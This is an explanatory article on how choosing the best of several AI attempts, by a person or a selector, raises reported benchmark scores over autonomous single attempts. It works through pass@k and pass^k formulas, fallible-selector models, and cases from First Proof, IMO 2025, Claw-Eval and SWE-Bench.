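# Human selection among several AI attempts in benchmark reporting, and how it differs from autonomous performance

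## Attempts, selectors and graders

*Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model did on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions working mathematicians had found but not yet published. For some of the problems, OpenAI said it was presenting "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". A mathematician who gives the model such a problem once gets one attempt and has to work out alone whether it is right. A score based on hand-picked attempts therefore measures the model together with the people who chose them, and it can be well above the model's score without human selection.

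A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of marking the answers, and its result is usually a single number, the share solved. That number depends on decisions readers rarely see: how many times to run the system on each problem, which run to submit, and whom to ask to grade it. Google and OpenAI both claimed gold-medal scores on the problems of the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). After the competition, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating AI capability as one quantity. In a comment reproduced in the blog post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, he wrote that what a tool can do varies by orders of magnitude with the resources and help people give it, and with how they report the outcome.

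### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program running it draws one at random, favoring likelier tokens. A proof of several pages takes thousands of such draws. An early draw can lead the argument to a different lemma and change everything after it, so two runs on the same prompt can produce one sound proof and one worthless one.

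Evaluators can reduce a model's randomness by lowering a setting called temperature; at zero, the model takes the most probable token every time. Runs still differ in practice, especially for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. A web search may return different pages, or a tool may fail to respond. For this reason, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran every task three times in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, even though they set the tested models' temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, so an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Running a benchmark several times evens out this variation, but it also gives evaluators answers of differing quality and the option of showing only the good ones.

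### The parts of a result

An *attempt* is one complete try by an AI system at one problem, from the prompt to a final answer (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). The *evaluators* are the people who run the system and report its result. When there are several attempts, a *selector* picks which one to put forward as the answer. The selector may be a person, the system itself, or a fixed rule such as "take the first". A *grader* then determines whether that answer is correct. The grader may be a person or a program, and for coding tasks it is often a set of software tests.

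A *harness* is the program that prompts a model, runs its tools and may generate and compare several attempts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested three harnesses from university teams, all of which call publicly available models. A score obtained this way measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic also points out.

In an *autonomous run*, no person intervenes between the problem statement and the final answer, even to choose among attempts. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a clear example. Its harness, Aria, proved 4,257 lemmas about a body of formal mathematics used to verify software. The campaign took about 16 days, and the only human action was starting the program. When Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, rejected a proof, Aria passed the error message to a model for repair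 and resubmitted the result, until Coq accepted it or the tries ran out. A run can therefore involve many retries and discarded attempts and still be autonomous, as long as the machine decides which attempts to discard.

Aria had an easy and certain way to tell good answers from bad ones, which First Proof lacks. The answers to First Proof's questions are proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that for now a human expert has to judge them. This makes expert judgment very valuable in choosing among attempts.

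### One problem under four arrangements

Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on the seventh First Proof problem twice, with a different underlying model each time. The problem is about whether a certain kind of group can be the fundamental group of a certain kind of manifold. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that version A's attempt was critically flawed, while all three experts accepted version B's. These are single attempts by two related systems, not two attempts by one system, but the logic of choosing between them is the same.

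Suppose first that the evaluators make *a single attempt*. They report a failure with version A and a success with version B. The First Proof organisers used this method in their preliminary tests. They gave each system one attempt and chose not to converse with it or "even re-run the queries", although they expected conversation to produce better answers. A score from single attempts describes what users get if they ask once and accept the answer. With only ten problems, the score depends a good deal on luck, which averaging over repeated runs reduces.

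In one form of best-of-n, the system makes n attempts and submits the one that its selector rates best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to students who work separately, then meet and hand in only the best solution. DeepMind did not have Aletheia choose between its two versions, but the published verdicts suggest how that choice might have gone. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think model, given a fixed prompt to act as a peer reviewer, rated every candidate proof correct, fixable or wrong. On Problem 7 it rated the flawed proof "fixable" and the sound one "correct", so a harness that preferred "correct" would have chosen the sound proof. On Problem 5 the same rule would have rejected the proof that experts accepted, which was rated "fixable", in favour of one rated "correct" that the experts thought was based on a misreading of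 the question. A score obtained this way is still autonomous, but it reflects both how well the system solves problems and how well it recognises a solution, and it requires extra computing.

In the third arrangement, the evaluators run *several attempts and a person chooses* one. DeepMind did this for its headline table, naming one "preferred solution" per problem. Feng and colleagues write that this choice "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". On Problem 7 they preferred the sound proof to the flawed one, so the problem counts as solved. The system wrote that proof autonomously, and nobody edited it, but people selected it. The score therefore describes the system plus these particular choosers, and others might have done worse with the same two texts. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used the pair to test an automatic proof checker,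 calls the mistake in the flawed proof a "highly concealed, fatal error". The test used a shortened version of the text with an unstated assumption spelled out, because the GPT-5.4 model had found the error so hard to refute precisely.

Finally, the evaluators can run *several attempts and count a success if any of them is correct*, without anyone selecting one. The graders mark both proofs, one passes, and Problem 7 counts as solved. Ye and colleagues call this kind of measure a "capability ceiling". It describes what the system can produce, but a user could achieve the same result only with a perfect selector, one that always finds a correct attempt if there is one. On Problem 7 the human choosers did as well as a perfect selector, so the third and fourth arrangements give the same result and are easy to confuse in a results table. The results match only when the choosers make no mistakes.

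Three standard measures need no selector, and each is averaged over the problems. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt, not chosen for its quality, is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k are. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls; the next section gives the amounts. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers must be able to rely on every time. Reporting only pass@k can hide a loss of reliability. When Ye and colleagues deliberately made agents' tools fail, the share of tasks passed at least once in three trials barely changed, while the share passed all three times dropped by as much as 24 percentage points.

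### Choosing is not helping

OpenAI's post mentions the selected attempts at the end of a list of other interventions. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some attempts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after hearing from experts. They also set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. These interventions all change what the final proof contains, while selection changes only which proof the public sees.

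Tao's comment makes the same distinction by imagining leaders of national olympiad teams. One rewrites the questions into a more convenient form or steers students towards promising approaches. Another gives no help but collects six solutions to each question and submits only the "best". The students still write every solution themselves, but a team that might not reliably earn bronze under normal rules could reach gold under some of these. In Tao's last variant, the leader quietly withdraws the team when no solution is satisfactory, so nobody learns it took part. This is also selection, because the leader chooses to submit none of the solutions. Aletheia has a built-in way to return no solution too, which it did on four of the ten problems, but DeepMind openly reported those four as unsolved.

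A human's contribution is harder to judge when they choose between attempts than when they give a hint. Picking one of two finished proofs conveys a single either-or judgement, whereas a hint may supply the idea on which the whole proof depends. Under First Proof's guidance to participants, which Feng and colleagues quote, the AI should not rely on people for "any mathematical idea or content". Feng and colleagues concluded that the rules did not appear to forbid selection, but added that it gives "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the capability being tested. Both points seem right, because a choice can contain no mathematics and still decide whether a problem counts as solved.

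Selecting among a model's attempts is sometimes hard to distinguish from helping it produce the answer. Feng and colleagues are unsure how to classify requests for clarification, because a referee's question need not contain any mathematics, but on problems this hard it takes an expert to know where to ask. OpenAI's retry suggestions involved selection, since someone had to judge which earlier strategies were worth keeping, but they also gave the model a hint. In a separate DeepMind effort on Problem 10, two people sampled outputs from the public Deep Think model and joined the best ones together, a form of selection close to editing. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, raised the problem with Scientific American: once people take part, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

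### Choosing is not grading

A selector compares the attempts with one another and chooses which to submit, before there is a result. A grader then judges the submitted attempt against a standard. Both jobs require much the same expertise, and in a small team the same people can easily end up doing both.

A mathematician who overlooks a gap while choosing an attempt will probably overlook it again while grading. Selection also makes such gaps more likely to matter, because when all the attempts are wrong, the selector puts forward the most convincing one. AI proofs can easily mislead in this way. In First Proof's second round, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees repeatedly found that solutions treated the routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. OpenAI at first believed that its attempt at Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after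 the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. The company did not say whether its staff had picked that attempt from several, so the case shows that insiders can misjudge a proof, but not that selection misled them.

A second danger is that evaluators may grade every attempt and then present one that passed, which in effect measures pass@k, whatever they call it. When the standard is open to interpretation, people who have already backed a proof also have a reason to interpret it generously. DeepMind counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. On Problem 8, five of seven experts judged that the proof met this standard and two judged that it didn't, although Feng and colleagues report that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics and differed over what the standard meant. To its credit, DeepMind had sought the extra opinions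 because an internal mathematician had doubts about the proof, which three outside specialists had already approved.

Using outside graders deals with most of this. In First Proof's second round, the referees received solutions labelled with random animal names and did not know which system had written each one. But a grader who sees only the final answer cannot tell how many other answers the evaluators discarded. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs, while Google submitted its own to IMO coordinators, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score of 35 points out of 42. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the olympiad's graders, disputes that such grading is "official", arguing that consulting individual coordinators is not the same as grading through the competition's own channels. Scientific American reported that Dolinar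 also said the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including whether any human had been involved.

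## How much choosing the best attempt raises a score

Allowing more attempts per problem can raise a score a great deal. If a system gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, five attempts will include at least one correct answer about 83% of the time. The published score rises by less if the selector sometimes fails to recognise a correct answer. The gain also depends on the mix of problems, since extra attempts don't help with problems that the system always solves or never solves.

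### Several attempts at one problem

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a particular problem is correct. Assume for now that p stays the same from attempt to attempt and that the attempts are independent, so one outcome doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds in every other case, so for this problem

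pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832, while pass^5 is 0.002.

Pass@k can never exceed k times p, so ten attempts can raise the success rate on a problem at most tenfold. If the attempts are independent, the first correct one is attempt 1 with probability p, attempt 2 with probability (1 − p)p, attempt 3 with probability (1 − p)^2 p, and so on. Pass@k is the sum of the first k of these terms, and none is larger than p. The limit holds even without independence, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

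Hard problems come closest to that limit. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex model on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. They give three examples on which a single attempt passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts raise these probabilities to nearly 1, 0.84 and 0.049. The hardest problem's success rate rises almost tenfold, but the problem still usually goes unsolved, and an even chance of solving it would take 139 attempts. The middle problem gains 67 percentage points, far more than the others, so selection can raise the score most on a benchmark full of such problems.

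Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k can be read as a best-of-k score in which the selector is "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". This is the perfect selector described in the previous section. Outside a benchmark, nobody has those tests or a finished answer to compare attempts with.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators don't know p. They make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and have to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The obvious method is to take c/n as the value of p and put it into the formula. Chen and colleagues show that this gives too low an answer on average, and they use a different estimator:

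pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt is wrong. Suppose a system makes ten attempts and three are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917, whereas putting 0.3 into the formula gives 0.832.

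The estimator is right on average because any particular group of k independent attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of being all wrong, and averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expected value. The simpler method is equivalent to drawing five times from the ten recorded attempts and putting each one back, so it can count the same failure twice, which can't happen in five fresh attempts. The better estimator can still be wrong for a particular set of attempts. If p were 0.3, the true pass@5 would be 0.832, and the better estimator would have overshot it here.

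The simpler method's bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't quite disappear even when n is more than five times k. Two companies with identical systems could therefore publish different figures just because one made more attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

For pass^k, the matching estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only correct ones. With three correct attempts out of ten, this estimator puts pass^2 at 3/45, or 0.067, while the shortcut of squaring 0.3 gives 0.09. On average, the shortcut makes a system look more reliable than it is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses both estimators. When evaluators make exactly k attempts, each estimator gives either 0 or 1 for each problem, which is unbiased but noisy.

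### Why an average cannot be converted

The formula holds for one problem at a time, but readers usually see only a benchmark average. Putting a published pass@1 into the formula therefore doesn't give a score they can compare with another company's best-of-five score.

On a hypothetical benchmark of ten problems, a system solves three with probability 0.9 per attempt and another three with probability 0.3, and it can't solve the remaining four.

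| Problems | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with p = 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | 59% |
| Three with p = 0.3 | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Four with p = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 36% | 55% | 18% |
| If all ten had p = 0.36 | 36% | 89% | 0.6% |

Putting the average of 36% into the formula gives a pass@5 of 89%, but the true figure is about 55%. This system can't score above 60% with any number of attempts, because it can't solve four of the problems. Using the average also gives a pass^5 of 0.6% instead of 18%, because it doesn't account for the problems that the system solves nearly every time.

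A system with a pass@1 of 36% can have a pass@5 anywhere from 36% to 89%. Its pass@5 is 36% if it always solves the same 36% of the problems and never solves the rest, and 89% if it has a 36% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Finding where a system falls in this range requires its results on individual problems.

Real agents' results are much closer to the mixed example. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software. DeepSWE-preview, in the harness R2E-Gym, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Putting its average into the formulas would give a pass@5 of about 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. A stronger agent, Devstral-2 in the harness nano-agent, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and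 a pass^5 of 49.1%, where the same calculation would give a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 10%.

The largest gain in that study from five attempts with a perfect selector was 24.9 points, which raised Devstral-2's score in R2E-Gym at temperature zero from 35.4% to about 60%. At the same temperature, the model solved 63.8% of the tasks in a single attempt in nano-agent, so switching to a better-suited harness raised its score slightly more.

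### A selector that makes mistakes

In a simple model, a fallible selector judges each of n attempts separately, approving a correct attempt with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. It then picks at random from the approved attempts, or from all n if it approved none.

An attempt can win approval in two ways: it is correct and the selector recognises it, with probability ps, or it is wrong and the selector is fooled, with probability (1 − p)f. Call the sum of these a, the overall approval rate. An approved attempt is then correct with probability q = ps/a. A rejected attempt is correct with probability r = p(1 − s)/(1 − a). The selector rejects all n attempts with probability (1 − a)^n, so

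success rate = q × [1 − (1 − a)^n] + r × (1 − a)^n

If p = 0.3 and the selector approves 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, the approval rate a is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. An approved attempt is correct with probability 0.66, and a rejected one with probability 0.05. With five attempts, the selector rejects all of them about 7% of the time. The success rate is 0.62, about double the 0.30 of a single attempt and well below the 0.83 of a perfect selector.

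| Attempts | Perfect selector | s = 0.9, f = 0.05 | s = 0.9, f = 0.2 | s = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

As n grows, the chance that the selector rejects every attempt approaches zero, and the success rate approaches q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). For the selector with f = 0.2, this limit is about 0.66, and ten attempts come within half a percentage point of it. The rate levels off because additional attempts supply correct answers and convincing wrong ones in the same proportion as before.

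When s = f, approval is unrelated to correctness, and the success rate stays at p for any number of attempts. When s is lower than f, selection lowers the success rate. Chen and colleagues found a mild case of this with Codex, where choosing the program with the highest total probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

In the limit, selection multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by s/f, which is 4.5 for the selector with f = 0.2. Odds of 3 to 7 become 13.5 to 7, a success rate of 0.66. The success rate can therefore never rise by more than a factor of s/f, just as pass@k can never exceed k times p. On a problem with p = 0.01, this selector can't raise the success rate above about 4%, while a perfect one would eventually reach 100%.

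Approving wrong answers lowers the limit more than missing correct ones does. If the selector approved every correct attempt instead of 90% of them, the limit would rise only from 0.66 to 0.68. Halving f to 0.1 would raise it to 0.79. With f = 0, the limit is 1 even if the selector misses many correct attempts, because the system can keep trying until one is approved. This was the case for Aria, which used a formal proof checker as its selector.

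### Measured limits and the cost of wrong answers

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on programming problems. Their selector was HumanEval's ordinary tests, and their grader was HumanEval+, which adds many more. Every correct program passed the selector, so s was 1, but some wrong ones passed too. One problem required a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

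Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model and measured what share of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct. This share is the highest accuracy a model can reach with unlimited attempts. It was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. They suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. Part of the effect would appear even without this, because weaker models write more wrong programs, and some of those pass the tests by chance.

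The share of wrong answers among those approved also rose as the models made more attempts, even though each attempt was as good as the last. This happened because a system solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so most of the later attempts go to problems it rarely or never solves.

The ten-problem benchmark shows the same effect when the selector has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 and the system submits nothing if the selector approves nothing. With one attempt per problem, the system submits a correct answer on 32% of problems and a wrong one on 13%. With five attempts, it submits a correct answer on 48% and a wrong one on 37%. Most of the new wrong answers are for the four problems the system can't solve, where the selector has a 67% chance of approving at least one of the five attempts.

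Most benchmarks count a wrong answer the same as no answer, so the score rises from 32% to 48%. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would be worse off, because their balance of gains minus losses falls from 20 points to 10. Stroebl and colleagues calculated this balance for real models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. It was much higher for some models, especially when mistakes did little harm, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The study covers only short programs written by models that are now old, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any selector that approves wrong answers at a steady rate.

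### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas treat attempts as independent, with a fixed p. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of an agent on the same task usually produced different text within the first 1% of the run. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file for the fault and the other searched a whole directory. The first run failed and the second succeeded. But attempts that differ in wording can still share a mistake, such as misreading the question in the same way.

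Choosing the best attempt can raise a score much less when the attempts share the same luck. For example, an agent might need a search service that works on half of all days, with p equal to 0.6 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. The average is 0.3, as before, but five attempts on the same day include a correct one only 49% of the time, compared with 83% for independent attempts. All five are correct about 4% of the time instead of 0.2%. In the extreme case, where every attempt is identical, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, so choosing the best attempt doesn't raise the score.

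Attempts can also be more varied than independence implies, for example if a harness tells the model to try a new method each time. Pass@k can then exceed the formula's value, though it cannot exceed k times p. Raising the temperature also adds some variety. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for the best of 100. If a company reports each score at its best temperature, the two scores come from different set-ups, and the gap between the scores isn't due to selection alone.

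If later attempts build on earlier ones, the chance of success, p, changes from one attempt to the next, as happened when OpenAI's staff suggested that its model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. The chance of at least one success is then 1 minus the product of the attempts' separate chances of failure, and part of the gain comes from the help.

The selector's mistakes may not be independent either. If every attempt contains the same persuasive error, a selector that misses it once will probably miss it every time. Suppose a selector with an average f of 0.2 accepts every wrong attempt on one problem in five and rejects every wrong attempt on the rest. With p = 0.3, s = 0.9 and five attempts, its average success rate is 0.70, higher than the 0.62 of a selector that makes its mistakes evenly. But on the problems where it accepts wrong attempts, its success rate is 0.28, slightly worse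 than a single attempt. The average error rate, like the average score, is therefore not enough to calculate the success rate after selection. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the false approvals they saw to a subset of problems with poor tests.

People who choose between proofs often rank them instead of approving or rejecting each one. The approve-or-reject model fits this less well, because a ranking makes finer distinctions. With many attempts, the result depends on how often wrong answers reach the very top of the ranking compared with correct ones. A selector who is good at spotting ordinary errors could still put wrong answers there too often.

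### Gaps measured in agents

Ye and colleagues' Claw-Eval benchmark shows how much choosing the best attempt could raise real agents' scores. Agents had three trials per task, and a trial passed if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. The table gives some of the results for the benchmark's 161 general tasks, such as handling email, calendars and customer records. Ye and colleagues added three newer models to check whether the benchmark had become too easy, and the table lists each one below its predecessor.

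| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.1% | 36.6% | 30.5 |

The gap is the share of tasks that an agent passed in some trials and failed in others. Selection can affect the score only on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2% of the tasks in all three trials, 16.1% in one or two, and 8.7% in none. Choosing one trial per task would therefore give a score between 75.2%, if the selector picked a failed trial whenever there was one, and 91.3%, if the selector picked a successful trial whenever there was one.

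These figures also give a range for how much perfect selection could add to a single attempt. On each task with mixed results, the agent passed one or two of its three trials, so its single-attempt pass rate on those tasks is between one third and two thirds. Claude Opus 4.8's pass@1 is therefore between 80.6% and 85.9%, and choosing perfectly among three attempts would add 5 to 11 points. For GPT 5.6 Sol, it would add 7 to 14 points. Ye and colleagues also publish an average score for each model, but it includes partial credit, so it isn't a pass@1.

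Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same pass@3 but are 15 points apart on pass^3, so a company that showed only the best of three trials would make them look equally good. The choice of measure also affects how fast models appear to improve. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, pass@3 rose by 10.5 points and pass^3 by 4.4. From GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.6 Sol, they rose by 8.5 and 2.7 points. In both families, the number of tasks the model could do at least once grew more than the number it could do every time. GLM improved almost equally on both measures.

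Gaps were wider on the 101 tasks involving video, images and visual design. GPT 5.4 had the best results of the nine models tested, with a pass@3 of 55.5% and a pass^3 of 25.7%, so it also failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it solved. Results were least consistent on video, where, averaged over the models, pass^3 was 37% of pass@3, compared with 53% for documents and images.

The formulas also explain why pass@3 barely changed when Ye and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random, while pass^3 fell steeply. If faults reduce an agent's chance of completing a task from 0.95 to 0.8, pass@3 falls from nearly 1 to 0.99, but pass^3 falls from 0.86 to 0.51. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three agents in the main test, the gap between the two scores grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points when 60% of its calls to the simulated services failed or stalled.

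## A person chooses among finished attempts: First Proof, February 2026

For the first round of First Proof, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research, along with encrypted copies of their answers, on 5 February 2026. Participants had until the end of 13 February, when the mathematicians released the answers. The questions came from fields ranging from stochastic analysis to symplectic geometry, and most were lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less, a limit the organisers chose because of what publicly available AI systems could handle at the time.

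Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI systems could solve such questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". Their guidance, which Feng and colleagues quote, ruled out mathematical ideas from people and said that the AI should not need people "to help it isolate the core of the problem". They also asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. But they said the round was not yet a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no marking scheme. In their paper on the second round, they confirmed that they had enforced no rules and graded no solutions in the first. Each company therefore scored its own results, using its own interpretation of the rules.

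### The organisers' tests of public models

On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They used two prompts, one of which told the model to reason without searching the web. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the models could produce a confident proof for every problem, but that only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

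The score of two out of ten is based on the best of several attempts at each question. The organisers used two models and two prompts, which made four combinations, and commented only on the best output for each question. Joe Kileel, who set Problem 9, found one answer essentially correct, while some others contained the claim that the algebraic relations he had asked for do not exist. Someone who asked once could have received either kind of answer. Kileel could tell them apart because he had already proved the result. The people who set the questions were about as reliable at picking the best answer as anyone in research mathematics could be, so the models' average score from single attempts must have been lower than two.

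Both successes were also close to existing work. Howlett reports that a nearly identical proof for Problem 9 already existed. Tammy Kolda, who set Problem 10, judged that the best answer was correct and needed less computation than her own, then found its main idea in an earlier paper.

The failures show what a person choosing between proofs has to catch. On Problem 2, some outputs solved a much easier version of the question, and the model only sometimes pointed this out. On Problem 8, Abouzaid knew in advance that the argument had to contain a gap, because it included no check that its separate choices of coordinates were compatible. He still had to read carefully to find where one of the two best proofs went wrong.

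### OpenAI's week with a changing model

OpenAI published its attempts at midnight Pacific time, a minute after the deadline. James R. Lee, one of its researchers, said the company was training a new model to reason more rigorously when the questions came out, and he tried the model on them over the weekend. It could already solve Problems 9 and 10, the two that public models had solved for the organisers. OpenAI believed the model solved at least three more as training went on, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4.

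OpenAI said it ran the model with "limited human supervision". But people suggested strategies for successive versions of the model to retry, asked for clarifications after expert feedback, passed material between the model and ChatGPT and, for some problems, chose the best of "a few attempts".

These stages are hard to separate. If experts had already commented on an attempt, whoever made the choice may have known whether it had satisfied them. OpenAI did not say whether the same people gave feedback, chose among the attempts and judged the final proofs. It later added an appendix of prompts to its collection of proofs, with examples meant to "simulate" the manual interactions. These can show what kind of help people gave, but not how often they gave it or which attempts they discarded. A complete transcript, which the organisers had asked for, would show both.

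On 14 February OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company believed six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Howlett noted the same day that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. By 20 February OpenAI had withdrawn its claim on Problem 2 and was claiming at least five solutions (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), with several others still under review. It based the claim of five on feedback from experts, but did not name them or say how many there were.

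### Why OpenAI's success rate cannot be worked out

OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts per problem or identify which problems involved a choice, so a reader who sees only the chosen proof can't tell how often a single attempt would succeed. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of producing at least one correct proof of a problem, and the chooser would always recognise it. The model's success rate per attempt would be 80% if it made one attempt, 42% if it made three independent attempts, 28% with five, and 15% with ten.

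Knowing the number of attempts would still not be enough, because if someone chose one correct proof from three, the other two might both have been correct or both wrong. The reader would also need a verdict on every discarded attempt, or at least a good estimate of how often the chooser picks a wrong proof when a right one is available. OpenAI's initial confidence in its Problem 2 proof suggests that this rate was above zero, at least if there were other attempts to choose from.

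The results also depend on when people decided to stop. Evaluators who fix the number of attempts in advance will sometimes end up without a good proof. If they keep going until a proof satisfies them, they will nearly always have one, and harder problems will take more attempts. OpenAI described the work as a "fast sprint" and mentioned no fixed number of attempts.

Pass@k also fits poorly because it describes repeated attempts by one system, whereas OpenAI's attempts came from several versions of a model, and its staff passed on what they had learned from earlier attempts. Suppose three successive versions had a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of solving a problem, and each tried once without hints. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 75%. That figure doesn't describe any single version, since three attempts by the first would give 27%, three by the second 66%, and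 three by the last 94%.

The same holds for OpenAI's five solved problems. The final version of the model might have solved all five on the first try, in which case the score understates how good it had become. It might also have failed on a problem that an earlier version had solved by luck. OpenAI could find out by running the final version on all ten problems again without hints and having experts grade every result.

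Lee described the sequence of successes as watching "a model get tangibly smarter day by day". He may well be right, since the company was training the model for this kind of work. But repeated attempts produce a similar sequence even if the model never improves. A fixed model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 74% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. If it tried each of three such problems once a day, it would solve about two of them over six days, and an observer would see its total climb. To show that training was responsible, OpenAI would have to compare an early version with a late one over the same number of attempts.

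### What DeepMind meant by "autonomous"

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent in which one component generates proofs and another checks them. Feng and colleagues pasted in the organisers' problems verbatim. They then used the fixed review prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think review Aletheia's output and write a corrected version of any proof with repairable faults. They say this pipeline guaranteed autonomy "in the strictest sense", because no person intervened while it produced the solutions. The experts who judged the proofs did not even ask the model to explain passages they couldn't follow.

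The pipeline also filtered proofs itself. Aletheia output a proof only after its checker accepted it, which took more rounds than usual on Problem 7. The review prompt then revised two proofs and rejected one for Problem 3 as wrong. On the other unsolved problems, the agents either reported that they had found no solution or ran out of time. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to withhold doubtful answers because they think many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable. OpenAI, by contrast, published an attempt at all ten problems and said afterwards which ones it believed were correct.

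DeepMind's definition of autonomy covers how the system wrote each proof, but not how the team then chose a preferred proof for each problem from those produced by more than one agent. The abstract's claim that Aletheia "autonomously solved 6 problems" is accurate for each of the six proofs taken separately. The total of six also reflects the team's choices, and the paper's summary table labels it "best of 2".

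Feng and colleagues wrote that the rules did not seem to forbid people from choosing the best of several attempts, but warned that doing so offers "a potentially huge performance advantage". Every proof that reached their team had already passed Aletheia's checker and the review prompt, yet experts later rejected at least one answer from each agent. A human choice at the end of such a pipeline is especially valuable because the remaining errors are those that had passed the automated checks.

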